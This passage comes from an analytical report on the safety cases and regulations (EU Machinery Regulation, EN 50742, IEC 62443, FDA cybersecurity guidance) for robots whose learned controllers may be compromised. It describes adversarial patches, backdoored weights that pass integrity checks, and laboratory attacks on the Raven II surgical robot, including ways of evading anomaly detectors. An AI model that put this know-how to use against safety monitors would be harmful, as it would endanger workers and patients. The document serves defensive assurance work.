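The estimator looks for a speed that explains the readings with as few false sensors as possible. It chooses a speed *x* and a table of attack values *E* to:

minimise the number of sensors with a non-zero value in *E*, subject to |*Y* − *φ*(*x*, *U*) − *E*| ≤ Δ

Here *Y* contains the sensor readings, and *U* contains the commands that the motors carried out. *φ*(*x*, *U*) gives the readings expected from the vehicle's physics, and Δ is the largest normal error for each sensor.

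Suppose three sensors report 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 metres per second, and each is normally accurate to within 0.1. A speed of 2.05 explains two of the readings, so only the 5.0 has to be false. If an attacker controls two sensors and the readings are 2.0, 5.0 and 5.1, the estimator will output about 5 and reject the correct reading. The method therefore works only if fewer than half the sensors are under attack. An attacker who controls one sensor can still shift the estimate slightly by staying within the normal error, so the claim is only that the estimate's error stays within a known limit.

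| Claim or assumption | Support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm keeps the error within a limit | A published mathematical proof | The proof needs an accurate model of the vehicle |
| The model of the vehicle is accurate enough | Physics, data sheets, laboratory measurements and mathematical analysis | The team did not carry out one of the analyses |
| The code solves the right mathematical problem | A widely used code generator, plus a review of the model it was given | Wide use does not rule out a tampered copy |
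| The code gets the right data at the right times | A computer-checked proof, plus a review of the system's design | The reviewed design must match the real vehicle |
| An attacker controls at most one of the three sensors | Separate software processes publish the sensor readings | There is no direct way to prove it |

The team traced the model back to the physical vehicle. To measure the resistance in the drivetrain, for example, they proposed lifting the LandShark off its wheels, running the motor over its full range of current and measuring how fast it turned. The argument also requires an analysis showing that their detailed and simplified models behave alike. They admit that they skipped this analysis and chose the simplified model by another method. Gaps like this are much easier to find in a structured argument than in a set of test reports.

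The assumption about the attacker deserves the most scrutiny. Separate processes make it harder to falsify readings from several sensors, but someone with root access to a computer that runs all three processes could falsify every reading. The team also considers attackers inside the vehicle's message network, who might likewise reach more than one sensor.

The case has limits even when nobody attacks. It assumes that the vehicle drives almost straight on dry, almost level ground, so it doesn't cover a LandShark turning on a wet slope. The vehicle could also hit someone even if its speed estimate were accurate. The team intended the case to be part of a larger one for the whole vehicle.

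### What test results can support

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues think accumulated trials and road experience are unlikely to demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's safety by themselves, especially given security threats, though some developers hope they will. For the same reason, the packing arm's record of handling a million bottles is unlikely to be enough by itself to show that the arm is safe.

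Mathematical proofs about a model can cover more inputs than tests can. A classifier *f* is pointwise robust at an input *x* if small changes to *x* never change its output, that is, if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* in a chosen neighbourhood of *x*. Developers can use such proofs as evidence in the verification stage of AMLAS.

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that these proofs justify much confidence. The neighbourhoods that researchers use are arbitrary, and nobody can list all the inputs that a vehicle will meet. Attackers can also make large changes, such as covering a stop sign. A proof of this kind might rule out attacks that make tiny changes to an image, as FreezeVLA does, but it would be little help against a large printed patch.

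Engineers who test a model of a system under simulated attacks also have to show that the simulated system, its use and its surroundings are realistic, according to Netkachova and Bloomfield. This applies to evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety. In 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to support a claim that someone could hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield say that a proper analysis would show the attack was not possible on certified flight systems, but their article does not include one.

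Even a realistic test covers only a limited period, so passing it cannot rule out interference that begins afterwards, as Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### "Unless the controller has been compromised"

Defeaters are easier to find if engineers add "unless" to each claim and try to finish the sentence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The paper classifies defeaters from six safety arguments, a small sample because few safety cases are public. One category is arguing from ignorance, such as assuming that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. For the same reason, the lack of recorded injuries from robot attacks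 is weak evidence of safety.

The Adelard templates distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. "The controller has been compromised" is usually an undercutting defeater. Suppose the packing arm's safety case relies on the controller having learned to avoid people. A compromise doesn't prove that the arm will hit anyone, because the attacker may do nothing, but we can no longer use the million bottles to predict how the arm will behave. A demonstration that a patch made the arm swing at a person would be a rebutting defeater.

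The effect on a claim depends on what supports it:

| Claim | What supports it | If the learned component has been compromised |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames | Tests of the detector | The claim falls |
| SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions | The model's own behaviour | The claim falls |
| The packing arm picks up only bottles | The controller's training | The claim falls |
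| The packing arm picks up only bottles | A gripper that fits nothing else | The claim survives |
| The packing arm stays slow when someone is within reach | The scanner and the speed limit | The claim survives if the attacker cannot change or deceive them |
| A blow at the reduced speed does not injure | Impact measurements with a plastic bottle | The claim survives while the arm is holding a bottle |

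A claim that falls may still be true, but the case no longer gives a good reason to believe it. The two rows about picking up bottles contain the same claim, and it survives only in the row where it has a mechanical basis. A safety case can therefore still support important claims when nobody can trust the controller's output, provided those claims are based on something else.

The LandShark's speed estimate is hard to place in the table. The estimator tolerates false readings from one sensor, but it also needs a true record of the commands that the motors carried out. A compromised controller that supplied this record could mislead the estimator without tampering with any sensor.

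Engineers can answer the defeater with an independent safety function, but that answer has its own defeater, "unless the attacker can also change the safety function". Each further safeguard raises the same doubt, so the argument must eventually rest on an assumption about what the attacker can do. The LandShark's case assumes that the attacker can compromise no more than one sensor in three, and the packing arm's case assumes that nobody changes the arm's safety settings without permission.

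Some doubt will remain, and there is no settled way to measure it. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect teams in many situations to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. That judgement can go out of date even without an attack. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company using another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so the robot may be running a different controller from the one in the safety case.

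## Rules for industrial robots and machinery

From 20 January 2027, the packing arm's maker will have to protect the arm against deliberate tampering before selling it in the European Union. This requirement is one of the main additions in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006.

The maker carries out a risk assessment, designs the machine to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, and records how it did so. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Makers usually follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements it covers.

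A robot arm without a gripper or a task usually counts as partly completed machinery, because it cannot yet do a specific job. If a company builds it into a packing cell, that company is the manufacturer of the finished machine. A machine that lacks only the software for its planned use already counts as machinery, so a maker can't postpone its duties by supplying the learned controller later.

The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and most household appliances. It therefore probably does not cover the hijacked vacuum cleaners, and it might not cover a Vision 60 robot dog built for an army.

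### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III contains five duties. For the packing arm, they mean roughly this:

- **Connections:** plugging in a technician's laptop, or linking the arm to a remote computer, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- **Hardware:** a port or network card that gives access to critical software needs adequate protection, and the arm has to collect evidence if anyone interferes with it.
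- **Critical software and data:** the maker has to identify whatever the arm needs to meet the safety requirements, such as the speed limit's program and settings, and protect it against accidental and intentional corruption.
- **Identification:** the arm has to be able to show, at any time, which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- **Evidence of changes:** the arm has to collect evidence when somebody changes its software or configuration, whether or not that person had permission.

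How much the maker has to protect depends on what counts as critical. If independent safety functions, here the scanner and the speed limit, keep the arm slow whatever the learned controller commands, the maker can argue that the controller's weights are not critical for that requirement. If the maker relies on the learned controller to stop for people, the weights become critical data, and the maker has to protect them and every route by which someone could change them.

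### Malicious attempts on the control system

Under section 1.2.1, control systems must withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Annex III defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of readily predictable human behaviour, but it does not define reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts. A maker could plausibly say that it did not foresee a foreign intelligence service attacking a bottling plant. That claim would be harder to make about an attack that exploits a missing password, or one that uses a printed patch after researchers have published working examples. It is also unclear whether a disgruntled operator is a third party. Section 1.1.9 avoids that problem because it covers intentional corruption by anyone.

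Some older-sounding duties in section 1.2.1 also matter for security. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after someone gives the stop command, and protective devices must remain fully effective or trigger a stop. These duties would not quite cover the Vision 60 flaw that lets an attacker lock out the operator, because a locked-out operator can't give the command. The rule on wireless control doesn't fit well either, because it covers a failed or faulty connection, and a hijacked connection may work perfectly for the hijacker. The maker would have to deal with this attack as a foreseeable malicious attempt.

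The control system must also keep a log of interventions and uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload. The log's only stated purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It might help accident investigators, but the logging requirement doesn't give injured workers a right to see it.

The requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but a maker that cannot fully meet an objective with the current state of the art has to get as close as possible. This allowance seems to fit learned controllers, since nobody knows how to train one that no attacker can mislead. It is a poor excuse for an arm that hits someone at full speed, because engineers have known for decades how to build a speed limit that is separate from the controller.

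### Does a trained model count as self-evolving?

The Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution after sale. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data about the safety-related decisions of any software-based safety system and keep the data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

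The limit on movement space is easier to enforce than the limit on task. An end stop or a safety-rated position monitor can keep the packing arm out of the worker's side of the bench even if an attacker controls the model. But an arm that picks up a knife may stay within its movement space while doing something outside its defined task. If a maker advertises a humanoid as able to do almost any household or factory job, the humanoid's defined task may be so broad that the rule excludes very little.

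Most current learned controllers stop learning before the customer receives them, and their weights stay fixed until the next update. It is unclear whether such a model counts as self-evolving, because the Regulation doesn't define the term. On a narrow reading, the behaviour has to keep changing in use. The Regulation's references to a learning phase and to the machine's "intended evolution" fit this reading well. Intertek (2025), a certification company that sells assessments, prefers a reading based on capability. It thinks a system trained before deployment can count if its developers designed it to adapt its behaviour based on that learning.

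Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation with a group of outside experts. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on safety functions that use AI. The first four chapters, including one on corruption and control systems, received official approval on 5 November. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November, the draft on AI did not yet have the editorial group's full approval. Even the finished guide will not be binding, so a court could interpret the term differently.

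The answer affects who has to check the machine. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Annex I of the Regulation lists the products that may need one:

| Part of the packing arm | Where it stands in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned controller that only moves bottles | Not listed | The maker |
| The laser scanner that detects people | Part B | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
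| A learned person detector that triggers the stop, if it counts as self-evolving | Part A | Always a notified body |

A maker with a fixed-weight person detector could therefore save a lot of time and money if the narrow reading is right. The choice of reading matters much less for the controller that only moves bottles, because it is not in Annex I on either reading and the maker can meet the limit on movement with equipment it probably needs anyway. When the European Commission asked for new standards, it similarly listed self-evolving machines separately from machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving components.

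Fixed weights also make tampering easier to detect. The maker can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, and the arm can check that its copy still matches. That check doesn't work on a model that keeps learning, because its weights are supposed to change.

### The draft standard for section 1.1.9

The standard EN 50742 is meant to give makers a practical way to meet section 1.1.9 and the related parts of section 1.2.1. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, released the draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), for comment in December 2025, and details may have changed since.

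The maker begins with an ordinary risk assessment of the machine's hazards, then assesses how an attacker could defeat the safeguards. It should remove vulnerabilities where possible, for example by disabling a port that only the developers needed. It should mitigate those it cannot remove, and tell the customer what to do about any that are left. Security measures must not weaken safety functions. For example, encrypting a stop signal must not make the arm stop too late.

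The draft treats the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability as unpredictable and sensibly excludes it from the threat assessment. The maker instead rates the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. Together these give an attack potential, which the maker combines with the severity of the harm to choose a safety-related security level (SRSL) for each safety function. The wording is not entirely consistent, though, because some levels apply where an attack is likely or "almost guaranteed to occur", which depends on the probability that the draft excludes.

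| Level | When it applies | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety system is completely isolated | No specific additional requirements |
| SRSL1 | Low attack potential, or moderate if the injury is reversible | Logins, permission for changes, and integrity checks at start-up |
| SRSL2 | Moderate attack potential, or significant if the injury is reversible | The same, plus periodic integrity checks and proof at installation that safety software is genuine |
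| SRSL3 | Significant or critical attack potential, for example a connection to the internet | Individual logins, role-based permissions, cryptographic integrity checks, and a start-up process that rejects altered software |

On the packing arm, a hard-wired stop button with no external interface could stay at SRSL0, while a software speed limit reachable from the internet would need SRSL3. Integrity checks at SRSL1 and SRSL2 can use ordinary checksums, even though an attacker can often recalculate them. At SRSL2, proof that the software is genuine partly makes up for this weakness, but only at installation.

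The draft's logging rules seem narrower than the Regulation's. They cover only changes to safety settings, safety software, screens that display safety instructions, and operator controls whose settings could create hazards. If a maker classifies the learned controller as unrelated to safety, an attacker could replace its weights and the draft would not require any record of the change. Section 1.1.9 refers more broadly to changes to the installed software, so a cautious maker would log new weights anyway. Logging them takes little effort and would help after an accident.

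The draft also leaves out makers' own servers. It covers a machine's interface to a cloud service but not the service itself, where Shark had to fix the flaw in its vacuum cleaners. An industrial robot maker with a similar server could apply the draft to every arm and would still need other rules for the server that controls them.

The draft also assumes that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards" and that the earlier risk assessment has found every hazard. This holds only if the engineers listed everything the machine could physically do, not just what the controller would plausibly do by mistake. An engineer might leave out "the arm throws a bottle" because no trained controller would do it, but an attacker could deliberately make the arm throw one.

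### Six weeks before the deadline

Manufacturers have had little time to prepare. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (January 2026), from the farm machinery industry and others, warned that people would interpret section 1.1.9 and the logging duty in different ways, and predicted that there would be no harmonised standards until late in the year. Many position papers called for the Commission to delay these provisions and align them with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products.

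In April, the European Commission said it foresaw no delay and hoped to see EN 50742 published in October and listed in the Official Journal before January, according to its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). By 5 October, the final draft had gone to national standards bodies for the last vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Even if the vote succeeds, the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission lists the standard.

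The timing matters most for products in Part B of Annex I. If no listed standard covers protection against corruption, the maker of a laser scanner cannot fully apply one, so a notified body will probably have to assess the scanner. Certificates under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but their holders may need a supplementary certificate for cybersecurity, AI or both. The packing arm's maker can still do its own assessment, but without a standard that authorities have agreed to accept.

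### Security levels in IEC 62443

EN 50742 offers a second route for makers that already use IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. The series grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
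| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | The same kind of attacker with extensive resources and high motivation |

Engineers set a target level for each part of a plant, buy components capable of reaching it, and then check what level the installed system achieves. They do this separately for seven areas, including user identification, system integrity and data confidentiality. A component can therefore be at level 3 for system integrity and level 1 for another area, so a supplier's claim of "level 3" is hard to interpret without knowing which areas it covers.

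For a machine's safety functions, the December draft requires selected measures at level 2 for identification, control of use, integrity and availability. It requires level 1 for restricting data flows and responding to events, and nothing for confidentiality. That omission is understandable in a safety standard, but it means the draft doesn't address leaks like that of the Unitree G1's secret key.

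The two routes are supposed to be equally acceptable, but they treat exposure differently. On the draft's own route, a speed limit reachable from the internet moves up to SRSL3. On the IEC 62443 route, the table of required measures stays at level 2 or below for every machine. The maker must also follow the series' secure development rules, which include threat modelling, so it may decide to do more than the table requires. A maker that applied only the minimum would be defending against a moderately skilled opportunist, and the people who reached the safety controllers with Triton were much more capable than that.

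### Guidance that connects safety and security

IEC TS 63074 is a technical specification about security threats to the control systems that carry out a machine's safety functions. It helps engineers identify how someone could exploit a vulnerability to stop a safety function from working, and what to do about it. For the packing arm, it would apply mainly to the scanner, the speed limit and the connections between them. The learned controller would matter mainly because an attacker could use it to reach those parts.

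IEC TR 63069, the technical report that recommends a security perimeter, covers industrial automation in general. Its three guiding principles are that security measures should protect safety functions from threats, that safety measures should not undermine security, and that engineers should resolve any incompatibility between the two. It also lets safety engineers assume that the security measures are effective when they evaluate safety functions.

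This assumption makes the work manageable, because the safety team doesn't have to repeat its analysis for every possible intrusion. But the last line of the packing arm's short safety case is the same assumption, that nobody changes the settings without permission. If the security team is wrong, the safety evaluation is wrong too, and the safety team's own work won't reveal the error.

### What ISO 10218 covers

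ISO 10218 is the specialist standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the space around them. The 2025 edition requires makers to assess whether a cyber threat could create a safety risk and, if so, to take measures against it, such as preventing unauthorised access.

The standard does not apply to military, police, underwater, airborne, space or medical uses. It also excludes consumer products, machines that carry people, and service robots that the public can come into contact with. Among the robots in the documented takeovers, it clearly covers only the ABB factory arm. The vacuum cleaners and Eiliko toys are consumer products, and buyers of the Vision 60 include armed forces. The standard might cover a humanoid in a factory but not one with the same computer and the same flaw in a retirement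 home.

Following ISO 10218 would not automatically satisfy the Machinery Regulation. As of April 2026, standards experts were comparing about 670 machinery standards with the new requirements. The European Commission said it would attach restrictions to standards that fell short, particularly on new subjects such as AI. A robot maker will probably need ISO 10218 for mechanical hazards and EN 50742 for tampering.

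### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act was going to add further duties for some machines, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety policy, explains that makers will now find the technical requirements for high-risk AI in the Machinery Regulation. This is meant to avoid separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission on workplace safety and standards, describes the change as a late amendment that was long contentious.

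The Commission has to write the requirements into Annex III through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union requires the delegated act to reflect specific parts of the AI Act, including those on technical requirements for high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the important provision for a compromised controller. It requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 mention none of these. Until the delegated act applies, makers must address attacks on learned models under those sections' general wording about corruption and malicious attempts, and they may use suitable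 standards written for the AI Act.

The change did not cause the whole delay. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machines are not necessarily behind other products. EUROGIP expects the result to depend on the delegated act's precise content, which seems right. If the act only repeated "where appropriate", robot makers would have little more guidance than they have now.

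Many learned controllers may also fall outside the new requirements. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product law requires a third party to assess it. A model that only moves bottles would probably not be high-risk. Whether a learned person detector is high-risk depends largely on whether it belongs in Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation, which again depends on the unsettled meaning of "self-evolving".

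### The United States and China

The United States has no general counterpart to the CE marking for industrial machines. Federal workplace safety law puts the main duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, includes the same cybersecurity requirement. It is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract and a court may refer to it after an injury. CISA's advice about AI in industrial plants is also voluntary. An American maker may therefore have to convince a large customer that its robot can withstand an attack, but generally does not have to show this to a regulator before selling the robot.

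China's GB/T 45502-2025 sets general information security requirements for service robots, which ISO 10218 leaves out and which can include machines in shops, hotels and homes. The standard is recommended, not mandatory. It focuses on the security of the robot and its data, while the Machinery Regulation is mainly concerned with injuries and covers security only where it affects them. A maker that met the Chinese standard would have useful evidence about logins, communications and updates, but would still have to show that the robot's safety functions work when those protections fail.

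### A compromised controller under the Machinery Regulation

No provision that applies in January 2027 mentions a compromised learned controller by name. The existing wording covers some kinds of compromise better than others:

| Kind of compromise | Main requirement | What the maker has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the model through its inputs | Withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts (1.2.1) | Which patches, objects and instructions are foreseeable |
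| Altering the model after sale | Protect critical software and data, and collect evidence of changes (1.1.9) | Whether the weights are critical |
| Poisoning the model before sale | No specific rule until the delegated act; the finished machine still has to be safe | How far to trust data suppliers and downloaded models |
| Taking over the host computer | Keep connections from causing hazards (1.1.9), and withstand malicious attempts (1.2.1) | Which safety functions the host computer can reach |

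Section 1.1.9 is a poor fit for a printed patch. The December draft of EN 50742 treats corruption as an accidental or illegitimate change to the machine's data, but a patch changes the scene in front of the camera, which the camera then records correctly. The draft's checks on incoming data are unlikely to help, because an image that contains a patch is still valid data. The maker has to use section 1.2.1 instead, which requires the arm to withstand the attack but gives no test for showing that it does.

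Poisoning before sale is even harder to detect with these methods. If the weights already contain a backdoor when the maker approves them, the signature is genuine, the fingerprint matches and the log records no intervention, because the arm is running the model its maker chose. The maker would have to look for the poisoning in its supply chain, or limit what the arm can do when the trigger appears.

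The Regulation doesn't require an assurance case as such, a test by hired attackers, or a separate computer for the safety functions. The maker chooses the evidence and, for an ordinary arm outside Annex I, judges whether it is good enough. A careful maker could assume in its risk assessment that the learned controller sends the worst possible command at the worst possible moment, and show that the arm still cannot injure the worker, while a less careful one could describe the controller as well trained and password-protected. Both could attach the CE marking, and an authority might not compare their reasoning until after an accident.

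## Medical devices and surgical robots

The packing arm's maker can usually judge its own evidence, but a surgical robot generally needs outside review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such robots before they go on sale, and in the European Union an independent notified body does. There seems to be no public case of anyone hijacking a surgical robot during an operation. The best evidence of what an attacker could do comes from laboratory studies, several of them on the same research robot.

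### Interfering with a remote surgeon

The Raven II has two surgical arms that copy the movements a surgeon makes at a console, which may be in another building or country. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the network link between the console and the robot at the University of Washington. Their 20 volunteers, all engineering students, used the robot to move rubber blocks on a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

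Delaying the messages made the task much slower. The paper gives times for three participants, who needed 33 to 65 seconds without interference and 72 to 745 seconds with it. It reports an average slowdown of about five times, but the times in its table give an average of nearly seven.

Participants coped better when the team altered their commands. The detailed results cover five people, all of whom finished the task. They adjusted within about 1.5 seconds even when the team completely inverted the arms' movements, but in surgery a blade can do a lot of damage in that time. Some combinations of changes made participants drop a block or move the arms outside the permitted area.

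The team also took over the robot completely, so that it no longer responded to the surgeon's console. As a safety measure, the Raven II's software stops all movement if a command would make the arms move too fast or enter a forbidden area. The team could trigger this stop with a single message, and could keep triggering it so that nobody could restart the robot.

Bonaci and colleagues recommend that a robot accept only messages it can authenticate as coming from the real console. In their test on a separate computer, encrypting the traffic took about 3 megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processor time. The test doesn't show whether the defence works on a finished robot. They also suggest limiting how many commands the robot processes per second and raising an alarm if it receives two streams of commands at once.

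### Commands altered inside the robot

The Washington team paid less attention to break-ins at the console or the robot, because they expected hospitals to control physical access closely. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, assumed that an attacker had already reached the Raven II's control computer, either through the hospital network or as an insider. They showed that malware there could alter motor commands after they passed the software's safety checks, making the arms jump several millimetres within a few milliseconds. Encrypting the link to the console does not prevent this, because the malware alters the surgeon's commands after they arrive.

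As a defence, the team built a detector that predicts what each command will do to the arm:

1. It reads the command on its way to the motors.
2. It uses a mathematical model of the arm to predict how the first three joints, which do most to position the tool, will move next.
3. It compares the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed with limits taken from 600 normal runs of the model.
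4. If all three are too high, it raises an alarm, and the robot can hold its last safe position or stop.

The aim was to catch any jump of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. The prediction takes about 0.011 milliseconds, so it fits easily into the robot's 1-millisecond control cycle. The team compared the detector with the Raven II's existing checks in simulated attacks:

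| What the attack altered | Simulated runs | Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's commands | 1,925 | New detector | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| The surgeon's commands | 1,925 | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| The motor commands | 1,361 | New detector | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| The motor commands | 1,361 | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The detector caught far more attacks than the existing checks, and did so before the arm moved. But the paper's headline figure, an average accuracy of 90%, does not show how often the detector raised false alarms, which it did in about one in eight of the runs with nothing to detect. Few surgeons would accept that rate if every alarm halted the operation. The existing checks also caught 13 dangerous cases that the detector missed, so a manufacturer would want to keep both.

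The detector needs protection too, so Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest putting it on trusted hardware just before the motors, much as Mohan and colleagues did with their separate chip.

### How many false alarms an operation can tolerate

False alarms add up quickly when a monitor makes several decisions a second. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, using recordings from a real Raven II to which they added simulated tampering. Their learned detector makes a decision every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 an hour. If 1% of these were false alarms, the surgeon would face about 158 an hour. Cutting that to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.006%.

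The team tested how small a tool displacement the detector could find, taking 1 millimetre as the largest clinically acceptable displacement. They first required only that the detector score a tampered recording higher than a clean one 90% of the time. By that measure, it could detect a sudden shift of 0.14 millimetres in the reported position and a gradual one of 1.3 millimetres. When they then set a limit on false alarms, the detector had no workable setting for any kind of tampering they tried. The paper's abstract says that a monitor can detect a sudden shift well below 1 millimetre, but for this detector that is true only by the first, easier measure.

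Very slow changes are even harder to detect because the robot's own readings drift. Over six hours with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from the reading of an accurate external sensor without any tampering. A slower check using the external sensor could detect a suspicious drift of 0.65 millimetres, but the team admits that an attacker who understood this check could evade it.

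A learned controller makes false position readings more dangerous. A surgeon who sees the tool in the wrong place can correct it, as the students at Washington did with their inverted arms. A controller that relies on the false reading may try to correct an error that does not exist and move the tool to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues mention SRT-H, a robot system at Johns Hopkins University that completed a long gallbladder-removal procedure on a lifelike patient without human help. Their recordings all come from a robot under human control, so they don't show how well the monitor would protect a patient from a robot like SRT-H.

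### Hospital delivery robots

Aethon's TUG robots deliver medicines and other supplies in hospitals, navigating with a built-in map and sensors. In April 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the system and named them JekyllBot:5. According to HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, the flaws affected all versions before 24 of the Home Base Server, which controls and communicates with the robots.

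CISA's advisory warned that an attacker could take full control of the robots' functions, stop them from working or obtain sensitive information (Paganini, 2022, *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*). According to the *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) from Cynerio, the company that found the flaws, an attacker could block or steal deliveries of medicine, obstruct the lifts, or use the robots' web portal to attack the hospital's staff computers. None of this happened, and Cynerio sells security to hospitals. But the possible attacks are still a reason for concern because, according to Cynerio's lead researcher, they needed only "a very low skill set" and no special privileges.

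The response was better than in many of the other takeovers. Cynerio reported the flaws through CISA and says the fleets at every Aethon customer hospital received patches. HC3 records that Aethon had put a mitigation plan in place.

A robot that only carries supplies does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it probably does not count as a medical device under US law, even though a patient could suffer if a medicine arrived late. The rules for medical devices would then cover an infusion pump on the ward but not the robot that brings the drug.

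### Section 524B

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to anyone who asks the FDA to clear or approve a "cyber device". This is a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a USB port is enough, even if the maker never meant the device to go online through it.

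The maker has three main duties. It must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, which includes making updates available. And it must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. Related systems include the maker's update servers and connections to hospital networks, so the maker of a surgical robot must include its own servers in the analysis. The draft standard for machinery would allow a maker to leave them out.

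The law says little about how to do any of this, so makers turn to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) for the detail. The agency issued this guidance on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from June 2025. RAPS, a society for medical regulation professionals, reports that some of the revisions match the guidance to the FDA's new quality management regulation, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still described the February guidance as the latest version in June 2026, and noted that its recommendations are not binding.

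A maker can therefore choose another approach, but it still has to satisfy the law and convince the FDA. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nurses' station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency says it would probably reject a claim that this software is as safe and effective as an existing product if the maker could not supply adequate data.

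### What the maker submits

The guidance calls for many documents, which should be more detailed for devices with greater cybersecurity risk. The right-hand column below applies the main ones to a robot like the Raven II.

| Document | What the FDA asks for | A question it should answer about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Risks across the whole system, from the supply chain to disposal, with the maker's assumptions | What happens if somebody on the hospital network alters or repeats the surgeon's commands? |
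| Architecture views | Diagrams and explanations of the whole system, its updates, attacks that could harm several patients, and functions that affect safety or effectiveness | Can anything change a motor command after the last safety check? |
| Security testing | Proof that each protection works, tests with malformed inputs, and attempts by skilled testers to break in | Can an outsider keep triggering the emergency stop? |
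| Software bill of materials | Every component, how long its supplier will support it, and its known vulnerabilities | Does the robot contain software that nobody maintains any more? |

The guidance recommends that makers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an adversary can alter, drop and replay messages on them. Bonaci and colleagues gave their attacker much the same powers, so a maker following this advice would have to deal with most of their attacks. The FDA also says that makers should treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities and weak protections as a reasonably foreseeable way for a device to fail. The EU's Machinery Regulation does not explain which attacks are foreseeable.

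The FDA tells makers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks for security, such as the one the MammoBot team proposed for its robot's safety limits. Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the agency recommends also requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch. The Raven II's foot pedal, which releases the brakes, is similar. A pedal protects the patient while the surgeon's foot is off it, but it does not protect against commands altered during the operation.

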